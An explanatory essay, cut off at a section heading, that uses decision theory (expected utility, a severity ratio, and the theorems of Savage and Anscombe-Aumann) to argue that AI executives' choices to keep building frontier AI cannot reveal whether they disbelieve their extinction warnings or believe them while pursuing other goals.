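# Why an AI Executive's Choices Do Not Reveal Both Beliefs and Goals

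## The question and the ideas it needs

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The heads of these four companies have warned publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm, and their companies continue to develop it. Some observers conclude from this that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Others conclude that the executives believe them but accept the risk for the sake of something else. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can help determine whether observers can tell which explanation is right. A person's choice depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they care about it, but an observer sees only the choice.

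The question reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Within days, Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people at the labs are building something they think could destroy the world. A psychologist writing in Down To Earth offered three answers: some think the benefits outweigh the risks, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and each company expects a less responsible rival to get there first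 if it slows down.

### What the executives have said

Insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI ends in disaster. Executives' figures do not all measure the same thing, though they circulate as if they did. Some speakers mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

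Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known number. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". The reporter in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not use those words.

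His earlier answers suggest a much wider event than extinction. On a podcast in October 2023, in a passage that the journalist Lovely quotes, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He included failure of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, conflict that AI stirs up among them, and a society that cannot cope. Extinction is one such outcome, so his probability for it can be no higher than the total and may be far lower. Press coverage has since merged the two answers. The Down To Earth essay, as it appears in NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, has Amodei giving 10 to 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", which combines the 2023 range with the 2025 wording.

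By September 2026 he had moved away from giving a single number. In a CNN interview quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said that there is some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high", and that he would rather estimate the risk separately for each path. He thinks the risk is very low if companies and governments take the right path, but could be higher than 10 percent if they take the wrong one. An overall figure would be an average of the risks on each path, weighted by how likely he thinks each path is.

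Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has given the same range of odds for two different events. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported that Musk put those odds on AI "going bad" while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. He did not say how bad. In a later television interview, quoted in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. Of the chief executives' figures, this one comes closest to a probability of extinction.

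Extinction is also the subject of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names three chief executives among the signatories: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it in good faith, because a small chance of so large a loss may well deserve priority.

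Altman's best-known remarks include no percentages. Lovely quotes him as saying in June 2015 that AI will "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime, and in 2023 that he does not think we are all going to go extinct. The first remark sounds like at least half a joke. Some other technology executives have never given such a warning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a reporter that he had never worried about the technology. Their conduct is not puzzling because it is consistent with these statements.

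### One choice between building and stopping

The executive's situation can be reduced to one choice between two acts, building and stopping. A state is a way the world may turn out, and an act is an option described by what it yields in each state. There are two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The catastrophe state is the one in which building would lead to human extinction caused by AI, so an executive who stops avoids the harm even in that state.

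A credence is a person's own probability for an event, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), and it doesn't have to be based on statistics. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI research, puts his credence in catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Axios reported that he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A wild guess is still a credence if the person acts on it. In this report, *p* is the executive's credence in catastrophe.

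Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. It covers everything the person cares about, which may include money and fame but also curiosity, loyalty or the welfare of strangers. Axios reported that in July 2025, after releasing a new model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it were not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". His prediction that AI would be good is about credence, while his wish to see it happen is about utility, because he values witnessing the event even if it turns out badly.

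Utility has no natural zero or unit, so an observer can fix two points on the scale for convenience, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures and use degrees of different sizes. Here, stopping has the value 0, and success, meaning that the executive builds and no catastrophe follows, has the value +1. Catastrophe then has some negative value, −*R*. The severity ratio, *R*, is how bad catastrophe is for the person choosing, divided by how good success is, with both measured from stopping.

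| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Build | +1 | −*R* |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the scale this way loses nothing. Suppose that on another scale an executive values success at 100, stopping at 60 and catastrophe at −20. Success is 40 better than stopping and catastrophe is 80 worse, so *R* is 80/40, or 2.

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the person's credences. Stopping has an expected utility of 0 whatever the credence. For building, the person has credence 1 − *p* in getting +1 and credence *p* in getting −*R*:

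expected utility of building = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*R*) = 1 − *p*(1 + *R*)

A person who chooses by expected utility builds only if this number is above 0. That requires *p*(1 + *R*) to be less than 1, which is to say:

*p* < 1/(1 + *R*)

The right-hand side is the person's risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone with those values would still go ahead. At the cutoff, the two acts tie.

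| Severity ratio *R* | Risk cutoff 1/(1 + *R*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 66 | 1.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

An executive with a severity ratio of *R* = 2 builds if their credence in extinction is below about 33 percent, while one with *R* = 66 builds only if it is below about 1.5 percent. An executive with a credence of 25 percent and *R* = 2 therefore builds, because the expected utility of building is 0.75 − 0.50, or +0.25. So does an executive with a credence of 1 percent and *R* = 66, for whom the expected utility is 0.99 − 0.66, or +0.33. An observer who sees only that both build can't tell which of them has which credence.

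The inequality also limits *R* when an observer takes a stated credence *p* at face value. If the person builds, *R* must be less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. So *R* is below 9 for a credence of 10 percent, below 4 for 20 percent, and below 3 for 25 percent. Amodei's 25 percent is his credence that things go "really, really badly", which includes some outcomes that people would survive. The limit of 3 therefore applies to his average valuation of all those outcomes, and he could still consider extinction more than three times as bad as success is good.

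What the person expects from stopping matters as much as what they expect from building. Return to the executive who values success at 100, stopping at 60 and catastrophe at −20, and suppose that this executive comes to believe that stopping would only hand the field to a rival they distrust. Stopping falls from 60 to 20. Success is now 80 better than stopping and catastrophe only 40 worse, *R* drops from 2 to 0.5, and the risk cutoff doubles from a third to two thirds, though the executive dreads extinction exactly as much as before. (If the rival's AI might also cause the catastrophe, stopping no longer avoids it and the 0 in the catastrophe column is wrong as well, a complication that the simple table leaves out.)

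The real debate includes more than the two acts in the table. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed but added that "pacing" AI development does not mean stopping, only going "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). An executive who wants to build more slowly rejects both rows of the table. The two-row table is still useful because it isolates the point at which credence and value become hard to separate, a problem that adding more acts does not solve. The analysis also assumes that the executive could have chosen otherwise, but a company's conduct is not always its chief executive's choice, since shareholders and investors press the leading companies to build fast, as Axios noted.

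### Identifying a credence and bounding it

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what a person prefers from what the person chooses. Someone who takes one option while another is available shows that they rank the first at least as high as the second. Applied to the executive, the method shows only that building has at least as high an expected utility as stopping, in that person's own estimation. In symbols, 1 − *p*(1 + *R*) ≥ 0. This single inequality has two unknowns, so it cannot determine both, and a general result in decision theory extends the difficulty to any number of choices.

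Suppose, though, that an observer knows that *R* is 2. If the executive builds, the observer can conclude that *p* is at most a third. This limit is called a bound, and the credence could still be 30 percent, 5 percent or zero. The credence is identified only if the data and the assumptions together leave one possible value. One decision to build therefore does not identify it, even if the observer knows the executive's values perfectly. A decision to stop would not identify it either, because it would show only that *p* is at least a third.

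An observer needs several choices with different stakes to put both an upper and a lower bound on an executive's credence. If an executive would build when catastrophe is three times as bad as success is good (*R* = 3), but would stop when it is four times as bad (*R* = 4), the cutoffs are 25 and 20 percent, and the credence lies between them. Smaller steps in *R* would narrow the interval and, in the limit, identify the credence. Bookmakers can do something close to this with a horse race by varying the odds. Nobody can watch an executive make such a series of choices with human extinction as the stake, and the method also requires the observer to know *R* at every step.

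In practice the observer has at best a range for *R*, and the bound on the executive's credence depends only on the lowest value in that range. If the observer can defend only the claim that *R* lies between 2 and 66, the decision to build shows only that the credence is no more than 33 percent, because *R* might be 2 for this executive. To get the much tighter bound of 1.5 percent, the observer must rule out every value of *R* below 66. An observer who assumes only that *R* is greater than zero gets no useful bound, because every credence short of complete certainty then fits the decision to build. At a credence of 99 percent, for instance, building still comes out ahead for a person to whom human extinction is less than about one hundredth as bad as success is good. Such a person would be very strange, but the observer can rule them out only by assuming something about what people value.

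## Two readings of the same conduct: disbelief, or belief with other goals

Critics and defenders of the AI companies often make assumptions about what people value, usually without stating them. Critics tend to assume that nobody would knowingly risk human extinction, while defenders look for a goal that could make the risk seem worth taking.

### The argument for disbelief

In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a report that says its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. No carmaker would behave like this, but Newport argues that AI companies regularly do, and he calls the habit "doom trolling". He was responding to a June 2026 report in which Anthropic discussed AI systems that design their own successors and the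 danger that people might lose control of them.

A warning costs almost nothing, whereas building frontier AI takes years of deliberate effort. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that these systems take "hundreds of millions and billions of dollars" and extremely specialised hardware, according to the transcript in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Nobody spends that much absent-mindedly. Someone who distrusts cheap talk therefore has a reason to treat the building as better evidence of what an executive thinks than the warning. The argument for disbelief then runs as follows:

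1. The executive says that building AI carries a serious chance of human extinction.
2. The executive builds it anyway, deliberately and at great expense.
3. Anyone who believed that the chance was serious would stop.
4. So the executive does not believe it.

The argument is valid, but its weak point is step 3, which is a claim about values even though it sounds like one about belief. If "serious" means 10 percent, step 3 is true only of people whose severity ratio *R* is at least 9, and a smaller risk requires a higher ratio. According to Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent. To infer from OpenAI's conduct that he did not believe even that figure, a critic would have to show that Altman's severity ratio is above 49.

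Newport defends something close to step 3, but his claim is about what the companies morally ought to do. He writes that if they truly believed in the danger, the only "morally-valid response" would be to stop immediately and use every resource to stop the other labs too. People sometimes do what they ought not to do, so inferring disbelief requires the further premise that these executives act as morality demands. Newport does not supply that premise, and he does not conclude that they are lying. In his New York Times essay, which West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) excerpts at length, he leaves open both real belief and cynical scaremongering, and condemns the companies equally for either.

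The same gap between "should" and "would" appears in an analogy from the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026). He argues in *Will AI Kill Us All?* that if a neighbour's home project had a decent chance of blowing up and killing everyone nearby, the community should stop it. He would say the same if the neighbour sincerely but wrongly thought the project was deadly and nobody else could tell. This is a good argument for intervention, and it works without settling what the neighbour believes. LaBossiere suspects that the extinction warnings are a rhetorical move, but he allows that the people who issue them may be right, or sincere and mistaken, and that even a liar could turn out to have told the truth.

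As a counterexample to step 3, one reader of Newport's site said that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks to humanity and carried on anyway. Another reader objected that those companies hid the harm, while AI companies announce it. The difference is real, but step 3 still fails if the first reader is right about what the oil companies knew. The difference does mean that anyone who holds the disbelief reading has to explain why executives would publicise a danger they do not believe in.

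### Warnings as advertising

The usual explanation is that warnings are good for business. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that very valuable companies need to be selling very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could cause extinction. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), it can "surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings. Axios reported that when Hubinger backed Coxon in public, many people took his post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", since it came weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

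In another version of the argument, LaBossiere thinks that large companies can afford to comply with strict rules that would keep new competitors out, so frightening the government into regulating makes commercial sense for them. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. LaBossiere adds that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening, such as privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. It also lets the companies present themselves as the good guys protecting everyone from somebody worse.

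A speaker can be sincere and still gain these benefits. Coxon wrote that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that the risk can be real and the warning still be advertising, "intentional or not". A sincere warning may have the same effect on investors as a cynical one.

The advertising argument weakens the warnings as evidence of belief. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that an executive believes in the danger at 50 percent. If 80 percent of believers would issue a public warning, but only 10 percent of non-believers would because they have nothing to gain, a warning should raise that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. If publicity is so valuable that 60 percent of non-believers would also warn, the probability rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true numbers, a warning is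 evidence of disbelief only if non-believers are more likely than believers to warn, and none of the commercial motives makes that plausible.

The advertising also seems unlikely to work. The economics writer Noah Smith compares the companies' message to a salesman offering a microwave that paralyses the customer's family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith thinks the pitch is terrible and the fears behind it are sincere. Newport is less convinced of a deliberate strategy than his essay might suggest. Interviewed for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he listed advertising, recruitment and regulatory capture as possible motives, but said the main explanation was probably Silicon Valley's culture, where people have come to think it normal that machines might replace humanity. He said the companies had "terrified the whole country", and took this as a sign that they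 were not playing an elaborate game.

He also said that their message changed as the companies began talking to bankers about going public. They played down their predictions of mass job losses and turned to warnings about AI that improves itself. This suggests that commercial pressure affects what executives emphasise. But it is hard to see why a company trying to impress investors would replace one frightening message with another, and Newport called the pattern "pretty erratic".

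### Who warned, and when

If fear of extinction helped to sell AI, the companies that profit most from AI should be spreading that fear. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked this prediction against what the current leaders of the largest technology companies had said. He found that Musk was the only one of them who had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence.

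Like Zuckerberg and Huang, the others mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people in all areas. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord that kills us all "overhyped". When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. There were partial exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google acknowledged that humanity might lose control of the technology.

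Lovely also retells an episode from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. So at least one executive expected talk of extinction to bring unwelcome regulation.

A reader's comment under Lovely's article suggests that the companies may be split because different business models profit from different messages. Microsoft benefits from open-source software through GitHub, which has argued against regulating open-source AI. It also benefits from its partnership with OpenAI, which has argued that the most powerful models should not be open. A company whose main product is a frontier model might gain from stressing the model's power, while a company that sells chips or advertising might gain if the public stays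 calm. So Lovely's survey is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about the few companies that do warn about AI.

His evidence about timing is more directly relevant to those companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Scott Alexander has since added more examples in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. By Alexander's account, Musk did not yet have any AI business when he called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. He later agreed to donate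 $10 million to safety research.

These executives could not have been advertising products that did not exist, but they might have wanted something else. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by calling AI a threat to the world. People can also change their minds over ten years. Lovely concludes only that what the founders said a decade ago was probably close to what they thought at the time.

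Later events also fit badly with the advertising theory, at least up to 2024. As OpenAI grew, Altman talked less about extinction. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but left out the threat he had described in 2015, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. The hearing would have been the obvious place for a scare campaign aimed at regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta then opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Amodei also became more optimistic in tone, publishing a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go. Lovely attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that the executives' views may have shifted. The trend has since reversed, as Amodei's call for a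 slowdown in September 2026 shows, so a sceptic can now attribute the renewed warnings to the approaching stock-market listings.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call concern about extinction a "corporate PR stunt", because the concern is decades old and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He said that the subject was taboo for most of that time and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. This history shows that corporate publicists did not invent the worry, but not that every executive who now repeats it is sincere. Krueger himself thought that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

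### Belief with other goals

At the same hearing Luc Thériault, a member of parliament, asked what to make of companies that warn about their products and develop them anyway. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, blamed the race between companies. He said two of their leaders had recently told an audience in Davos that they would like to slow down but felt unable to. Krueger agreed and added that some people in the industry want to make "tons of money" and others want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Both men assumed that the executives believe the warning and explained their conduct by something else the executives care about.

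Amodei explains his conduct chiefly by the benefits of AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has personal reasons for impatience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Hopes like these lower the severity ratio, *R*, even though extinction seems just as bad as before. Suppose someone considers extinction four times as bad as success is good, and then comes to expect twice as much good from success. *R* falls from 4 to 2, and the risk cutoff rises from 20 to 33 percent.

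Amodei's other justification is that somebody worse would build AI if Anthropic did not. He writes that abstaining either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building too fast is reckless. Anthropic has therefore sought "a middle way", hoping to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety. Smith thinks this kind of reasoning matters most inside the labs, more than the hope that AI will make its builders immortal. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic expect Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build superintelligence if they don't. A person who thinks this way sees little value in stopping, which also lowers *R*.

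There is also evidence of a less flattering goal, ambition. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, where an ethics adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a dangerous arms race. The adviser said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Musk has said that he dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it would happen with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Both men could have said these things whether they believed extinction was quite likely or very unlikely.

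A few people apparently do not regard human extinction as a loss. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist" and called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". Lovely attributes this to multiple independent sources, but it is a second-hand account of private conversations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked in public whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. If someone prefers a world that AI has inherited to one in which nobody builds it, they prefer catastrophe to stopping, and *R* is negative. With *R* = −0.5, for example, the expected utility of building is 1 − 0.5*p*, which stays above zero even when *p* is 1. Such a person would build even if they were certain of human extinction, so their decision to build would be no evidence of their credence.

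### Beliefs that people state but do not feel

Yudkowsky and Soares have talked with several of the founders in person. They urged Altman and Musk not to start OpenAI, and they advised Amodei against scaling up AI models before he joined it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* begins with the cynic's explanation that a researcher who expects rivals to destroy the world anyway may as well take the large salary and the prestige, since staying out of the field would barely change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is part of the story, particularly for Musk, but think it makes people sound more calculating than they are.

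Another part of their explanation is habit. AI researchers routinely exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this has made the numbers seem ordinary. They note that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The comparison is a good criticism of the industry's standards, but it doesn't show what AI executives believe. Bridge engineers know how to reach their target at a reasonable cost, whereas an AI executive who insisted on the same odds might have to stop building altogether.

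Another proposed explanation is optimism. Founders of bold companies tend to overestimate their chances, and a first-time contractor who admits to a 20 percent risk of delay is probably giving the lowest figure that still sounds reasonable. On this account, an executive's stated estimate of risk may be sincere but lower than the evidence warrants.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some executives do not fully believe what they say. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and great companies. It lacks the grief or horror they would expect from someone picturing the deaths of friends and children. They call this absence a "missing mood", a phrase they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan.

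An executive like this fits neither reading neatly. Decision theorists usually use "credence" to mean the probability that guides a person's choices. Imagine an executive with a severity ratio of 9 who tells an interviewer that the risk is 20 percent and then keeps building. The risk cutoff for *R* = 9 is 10 percent, so the probability that guides the executive's work must be below 10 percent, even if the executive answered sincerely. But an observer would see the same conduct from someone who fully felt the 20 percent risk and had a severity ratio of 3. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their psychological account as a guess, and a missing mood is weak evidence for it, since people often joke about things that frighten them.

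They also write that some people in 2015 thought controlling superintelligence might be really difficult, and "none of them founded OpenAI". If everyone had the same values, the founders would tend to be the people who thought catastrophe least likely. But if everyone thought catastrophe equally likely, the founders would tend to be those who minded it least or wanted success most. An observer who knows only that founders are unusual therefore can't tell whether they differ in their beliefs or their goals.

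### LeCun's dilemma

In 2025, a user of the social network Threads asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer" or an "AI Hyper". LeCun replied, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'." According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw only two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that nobody else was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI.

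The first option in LeCun's dilemma combines two opposite claims about belief. An intellectually dishonest person, in the most natural sense, issues warnings without believing them, while a morally corrupt person may believe them completely and not care enough about the people who would die. A person with a superiority complex may both believe in the danger and care about humanity, but thinks AI is more dangerous in other people's hands. LeCun also leaves out the person Amodei claims to be, who takes the risk seriously and expects AI to do enormous good.

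Each type can be written as a credence and a severity ratio. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Type of executive | Credence in catastrophe | *R* | Expected utility of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest: warns without believing | 0.1% | 9 | +0.99 |
| Corrupt: believes, but cares little about other people | 25% | 1 | +0.50 |
| Superior: believes, and dreads leaving AI to others | 25% | 0.5 | +0.63 |
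| Hopeful: believes, and expects huge benefits for everyone | 25% | 1 | +0.50 |

LeCun's evidence is that Amodei warns about AI and keeps building it, but all four executives in the table do the same. The corrupt executive cares only mildly about success and catastrophe, while the hopeful one cares intensely about both, yet their severity ratios are the same. No choice between building and stopping could tell these two apart, although most people would judge them very differently.

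Fortune (2025) reported that in a July 2025 podcast interview, Amodei denied trying to control the AI industry and said how angry it made him to be called a doomer. His denial doesn't help much in working out which type of executive he is either, because an executive of any of these types would probably have said the same.

LeCun also called Amodei "deluded" about the dangers and power of current AI. That is a judgement about the accuracy of Amodei's beliefs, and it fits awkwardly with dishonesty, because a person has to hold a belief to be deluded by it.

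### What each side would have to show about values

To show that building does not imply disbelief, defenders need only one credible set of values under which a believer would keep building, and Amodei's hopes for medicine may be enough. Showing that a particular executive is sincere is harder, because it requires evidence of that executive's values besides the decision to build. Otherwise, defenders would be inferring the values from the decision and then using them to explain it.

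Old statements can show whether a justification came before the conduct it is supposed to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that engineers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, which is not what people said when OpenAI began. But in the February 2015 post that Alexander quotes, Altman already hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman system. So the wish for the right people to get there first predates OpenAI, even if the argument about China came later.

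Critics have to show that the executive's severity ratio is too high for the stated credence, which means ruling out every lower ratio, whether it comes from great hopes, fear of a rival or indifference to other people. The advertising argument makes this harder because it portrays the executive as willing to frighten millions of people for money, while step 3 requires the same executive to care too much about human survival to gamble with it. Both can be true, since many people who would lie for profit would not kill for it. Critics could also reply that a purely selfish executive would die in the catastrophe too, but that executive also stands to gain a great deal from success, and the severity ratio depends on both the loss and the gain.

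## Why choices alone cannot decide between the readings

Critics and defenders both need to know an executive's values, and one decision to build does not reveal them. Decision theorists have worked on this problem since the 1920s, many of them hoping to measure belief through choice. Their results support a third position, that choices cannot favour either reading, whether they come from a long record of the executive's decisions or from bets designed for the purpose. Even a complete record of everything a person would choose fixes only the product of probability and utility in each state, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. Wakker and Zank (1999) accept this in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, writing that once the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it arrives, only the products are meaningful, and splitting them into a probability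 and a utility has little significance.

### Bets as a measure of belief

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that probability is a degree of belief, revealed by the bets a person will accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently in the 1920s and published it in 1937, according to *On rereading Savage* (2021). Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. A person who considers $25 a fair price has a betting quotient of 25/100, and Ramsey and de Finetti took this number to be the person's degree of belief, or credence, that the event will happen.

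The bettor has a reason to name an honest price if an opponent then decides who buys and who sells. If someone whose credence is 25 percent names $40, the opponent sells them a ticket that they think is worth only $25. If they name $10, the opponent buys the ticket from them for less than they think it is worth. The prices for different tickets also have to fit together. A person who will pay $30 for a ticket on rain tomorrow and $80 for a ticket on no rain can spend $110 on a pair that is certain to pay $100. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and people can avoid it only if their betting quotients obey the rules of probability.

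De Finetti wrote that a person's probability for an event is "revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet" on it (quoted in Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) explains why bets seemed so suitable for this purpose. Most actions are attempts to change the world, but a bettor only tries to profit from the way they think the world is going. If we know that someone prefers more money to less, their choice of bet looks like a direct sign of what they expect.

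De Finetti's method recovers a person's beliefs only if each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last, and only if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. Later theorists removed the first restriction, but the second was much harder to remove.

### Savage's theorem and state-independent utility

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential version of the method in 1954. He started with a person's preferences over acts, where an act can assign any consequence to any state, and laid down postulates that those preferences should satisfy. One requires that the person can rank all acts consistently. Another, the "sure-thing principle", requires that the ranking of two acts does not depend on states in which both give the same result. Savage proved that a person who satisfies all the postulates chooses as if they were maximising expected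 utility.

According to the theorem as textbooks usually state it, the person's choices completely determine their probabilities, and also their utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. If so, an observer with enough data on an AI executive's choices could in principle work out the executive's credence in catastrophe without asking.

But the theorem uses a single utility function for every state, so a $100 prize has the same utility whether it arrives in a good state or a terrible one. This is called state-independent utility. Under state-dependent utility, the same outcome is worth more in some states than in others.

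Part of the assumption appears in two of Savage's postulates, which constrain what people choose. Postulate P3 requires that if a person prefers one consequence to another outright, they also prefer it within every event that matters to them. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give the example of someone out for a stroll who prefers carrying an umbrella in the rain and not carrying one in the sun, which is sensible but violates P3.

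Postulate P4 requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Karni and Schmeidler show how life insurance can break this rule. Suppose a person is indifferent to financial risk while alive but cautious about money left to their heirs, so that *x* dollars have a utility of *x* if the person lives and √*x* if the person dies. They can bet on an event with a probability of 1/20, in which they are alive, or on an event with a probability of 1/3, in which they are dead. When the prize is $100, the first bet has an expected utility of 5 and the second 3.3. When the prize is $25, the figures are 1.25 and 1.67, so the person switches to the second bet. An observer who inferred beliefs from these bets would reach opposite conclusions about which event was more likely, depending on the prize.

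Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler theorem in 1963. They made the consequence in each state a lottery with known chances, like a spin of a roulette wheel, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Because of this averaging, they needed only one axiom about state independence. Wakker and Zank explain that if a person ranks all such lotteries the same way in every state, the utility functions for different states can differ only in their zero point and their unit.

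Choices alone do not show whether a person benefits equally from money in every state. Suppose a person's choices show that gaining $100 counts three times as much in one state as in the other. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem attributes the whole difference to probability, and gives the states probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. But a person who thinks the two states equally likely, and who benefits three times as much from money in the first, would make the same choices. This person also satisfies the theorem's axioms, so the axioms do not rule out this explanation.

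The theorist assumes state-independence again when interpreting the results. The postulates guarantee that a state-independent utility function can describe the person's choices, and the theorist then takes that function to be the person's real one. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this a "convention" that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for behaviour. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if the theorist has already adopted this convention.

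### Aumann's letter and Mr Smith

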